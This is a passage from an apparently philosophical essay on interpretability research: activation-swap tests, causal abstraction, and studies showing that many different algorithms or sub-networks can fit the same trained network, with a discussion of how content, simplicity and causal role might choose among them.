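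*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns the rotation with the highest accuracy instead of trying every set of units. They applied it to a network that had learned to report whether the objects in one pair match if and only if those in another pair do. The method found directions for "the first pair match" and "the second pair match" with an accuracy of 100 per cent.

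In the other task in Geiger and colleagues' study, a language model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word. The researchers proposed an algorithm with a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and again reached 100 per cent on the swapping test. But the part of the network they had found stored the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. In the network that compared pairs, they could not break the relation down in this way. A perfect score on the swapping test therefore does not settle what a network stores. The researchers found the difference between the two networks by further analysing the same activations, without relying on a theory of content.

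### Implementation first, representation afterwards

The method is now part of a general theory. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes sparse autoencoders, activation swaps and several other techniques in terms of this theory. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to explain what it takes to implement a computation. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe its states without losing information, as we did by turning the axes, and then group the re-described states so that they behave as the algorithm's variables do.

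They illustrate the grouping with a network built by hand. One of its units outputs the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't, and its neighbour outputs the amount by which y exceeds x. If x and y are each 0 or 1, the pair's activations are 0, 0 when the inputs match, and either 1, 0 or 0, 1 when they differ. The algorithm has one state for "different", which covers both of the last two patterns. Here the weights already justify the grouping, since the next layer receives only the sum of the two activations, which is the same for 1, 0 and 0, 1. With the three-level gate, by contrast, nothing inside the device determined where the middle level belonged.

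Geiger, Harding and Icard think that content usually comes after this step. They assume that the system's inputs and outputs already have contents. On their view, a state in between represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. A variable that correlates with whether two faces have the same expression, and helps produce the right answer because of this correlation, represents sameness of expression. The part of the network that corresponds to the variable inherits this content. Like Coelho Mollo, they put computation before representation.

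The requirement that a state can be wrong is hard to apply to a trained network. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and so gives a wrong answer. It has misrepresented the pair if we describe it as running an algorithm that tests for matches. But the same algorithm with an added clause about that pair describes the network perfectly, and on that description it has made no mistake. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, although it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this preference may be justified if the larger system tends to correct such answers, or if simpler algorithms predict more.

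Another difficulty is how much re-description to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair match and, directly from all four inputs, the final answer. No component computes whether the second pair match. But they match exactly when the circuit's two values are equal, so re-describing the circuit can give it a variable for the second pair. Changing this variable means replacing some of the circuit's operations, not just setting a value. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, though they admit that we might not want to explain its success that way.

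### How many descriptions pass the tests

If we allow every re-description, the tests cannot rule out any algorithm that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues prove that any such algorithm is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions. The main ones are that every input produces a distinct pattern in every layer, that each layer could in principle lead to any answer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm. If every input has its own pattern, a sufficiently complicated translation can sort the patterns in whatever way the algorithm requires. This revives the worry that even a rock can be said to compute, although here the mapping has to survive interventions.

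Their experiments suggest that such translations are possible in practice. Using a flexible non-linear translation, they matched the algorithm for comparing pairs to a small network with random weights, with over 80 per cent accuracy. They also tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The two smallest models never learned the task, but at every size, a model with random weights matched the algorithm almost perfectly.

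The translations had low accuracy when the sentences in the final test used different names from those in training. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations, accuracy rose roughly in step with the largest model's performance as it learned the task. They were inclined to take this as support for the linear hypothesis but said they could not justify the inclination formally.

Restricting the translations doesn't bring the number of descriptions down to one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every possibility. One had two layers of three units and computed exclusive or. They first removed parts of it in every possible combination and found 85 sub-networks that still gave every answer correctly. They then found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the units of each sub-network as logic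 gates. Finally, they started from two candidate algorithms and tried to locate them in the network by swapping activations. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 different places altogether.

| Size of each hidden layer | Typical number of readings, starting from sub-networks | Typical number of perfect locations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 38 | 8 |
| 5 units | 910,000 | 3,700 |

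These figures are medians over many networks. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one location. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 working sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues deliberately didn't count readings that differ only by exchanging 0 and 1, but their count still includes readings that group activation levels differently, as with the three-level gate. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when neither input is on, 0.4 when one is, and 0.9 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if the boundary is at 0.2 and an AND gate if it is at 0.6. But the next unit applies neither boundary and simply multiplies the activation it receives by a weight. Some of the 536 readings therefore exist only because the researchers required every unit to be a two-valued gate, and the advice to stay with the most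 basic function would remove them. That advice wouldn't help choose among the 85 sub-networks, which are different selections of units and connections.

Similar results have since appeared for language models. In Yavuz's other experiment, three models answered questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba to reach the answer Scar. Copying the activations of 12 units from the simpler question about Simba made the models begin their answer with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random units never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the question about Scar, four units were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no units in common would each have reversed it alone.

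Other studies vary the analysis instead of the units. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a sub-network with others of the same meaning can yield a substantially different sub-network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs that such sub-networks are not unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares several defensible ways of doing the analysis and reports that the resulting sub-networks are not functionally interchangeable. If they all performed the same computation, the differences between them might not matter.

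### Content, simplicity or causal role

Brains and networks can have redundant parts, so not all of this multiplicity is indeterminacy. If two separate groups of units can each make a model answer "Simba", both may be vehicles, just as two copies of a file both store the same text. Cases are harder when two descriptions of the same activations give conflicting accounts of which states there are.

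On the semantic account, content seems to rule out the random networks. They have no history of learning, so on a theory that derives content from history, nothing inside them represents Juana or Kristi, however well some translation fits. But the 85 sub-networks that compute exclusive or are parts of one network, which learned from one set of examples, and they all give the same answers. So neither their history nor the content of their inputs and outputs distinguishes them. The content of the units in between could, but the rival interpretations differ on exactly that content, and Geiger, Harding and Icard would derive it from the algorithm we were trying to choose.

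Simplicity helps more, up to a point. Preferring rotations to arbitrary translations removes the most contrived matches. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest sub-network still left more than one candidate, and they question why an explanation should be rejected for having one more unit than another. Simplicity also has a drawback in sparse autoencoders. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the oldest type gave almost perfectly reproducible features but reconstructed the activations less accurately than the type in which a tenth of the features were unstable.

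Causal role alone hasn't produced a unique answer either, since every description in these studies passed a causal test. The tests were often narrow, however, with a single task and a fixed set of inputs, and broader tests rule out more descriptions. Méloux and colleagues trained some networks on several logic gates at once and found fewer valid descriptions as they added tasks, up to about four tasks. Yavuz's groups of units kept their effect when the question was rephrased but lost most of it on other questions.

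Causal tests may also support coarser vehicles than researchers have been looking for. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider blocks of several activations that together encode one variable. They prove that every match between blocks and variables survives any reversible re-description inside each block, but at least one match fails if the re-description mixes blocks. Suppose one activation stores p, another stores q, and we replace the first with "p or q but not both". No information is lost, but setting p to 0 now means copying q into the new activation, and we need both activations to recover p. Zaghw and colleagues conclude that the stable unit for interventions is the whole block. This agrees with the finding that autoencoders' individual features changed from run to run while the region they occupied stayed the same. There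 may be a fact about which region is the vehicle even if there is no fact about which direction inside it is.

Geiger, Harding and Icard would narrow the choice by asking which descriptions still hold on inputs not used to find them. They cite research in which directions found by linear methods helped predict how a language model would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task. A translation that fits only the names used to find it fails this test, as the flexible translations did.

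The semantic theorist can object that content is still needed, because someone has to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. A researcher who has found directions for "the price is above the lower limit" in dollars tries them on prices in Turkish lira because those are prices too. But this shared content doesn't determine the result. If the same directions control the model's answers in lira, they are vehicles for both currencies. If they don't, the model handles the two currencies differently, even if the questions look alike to us.
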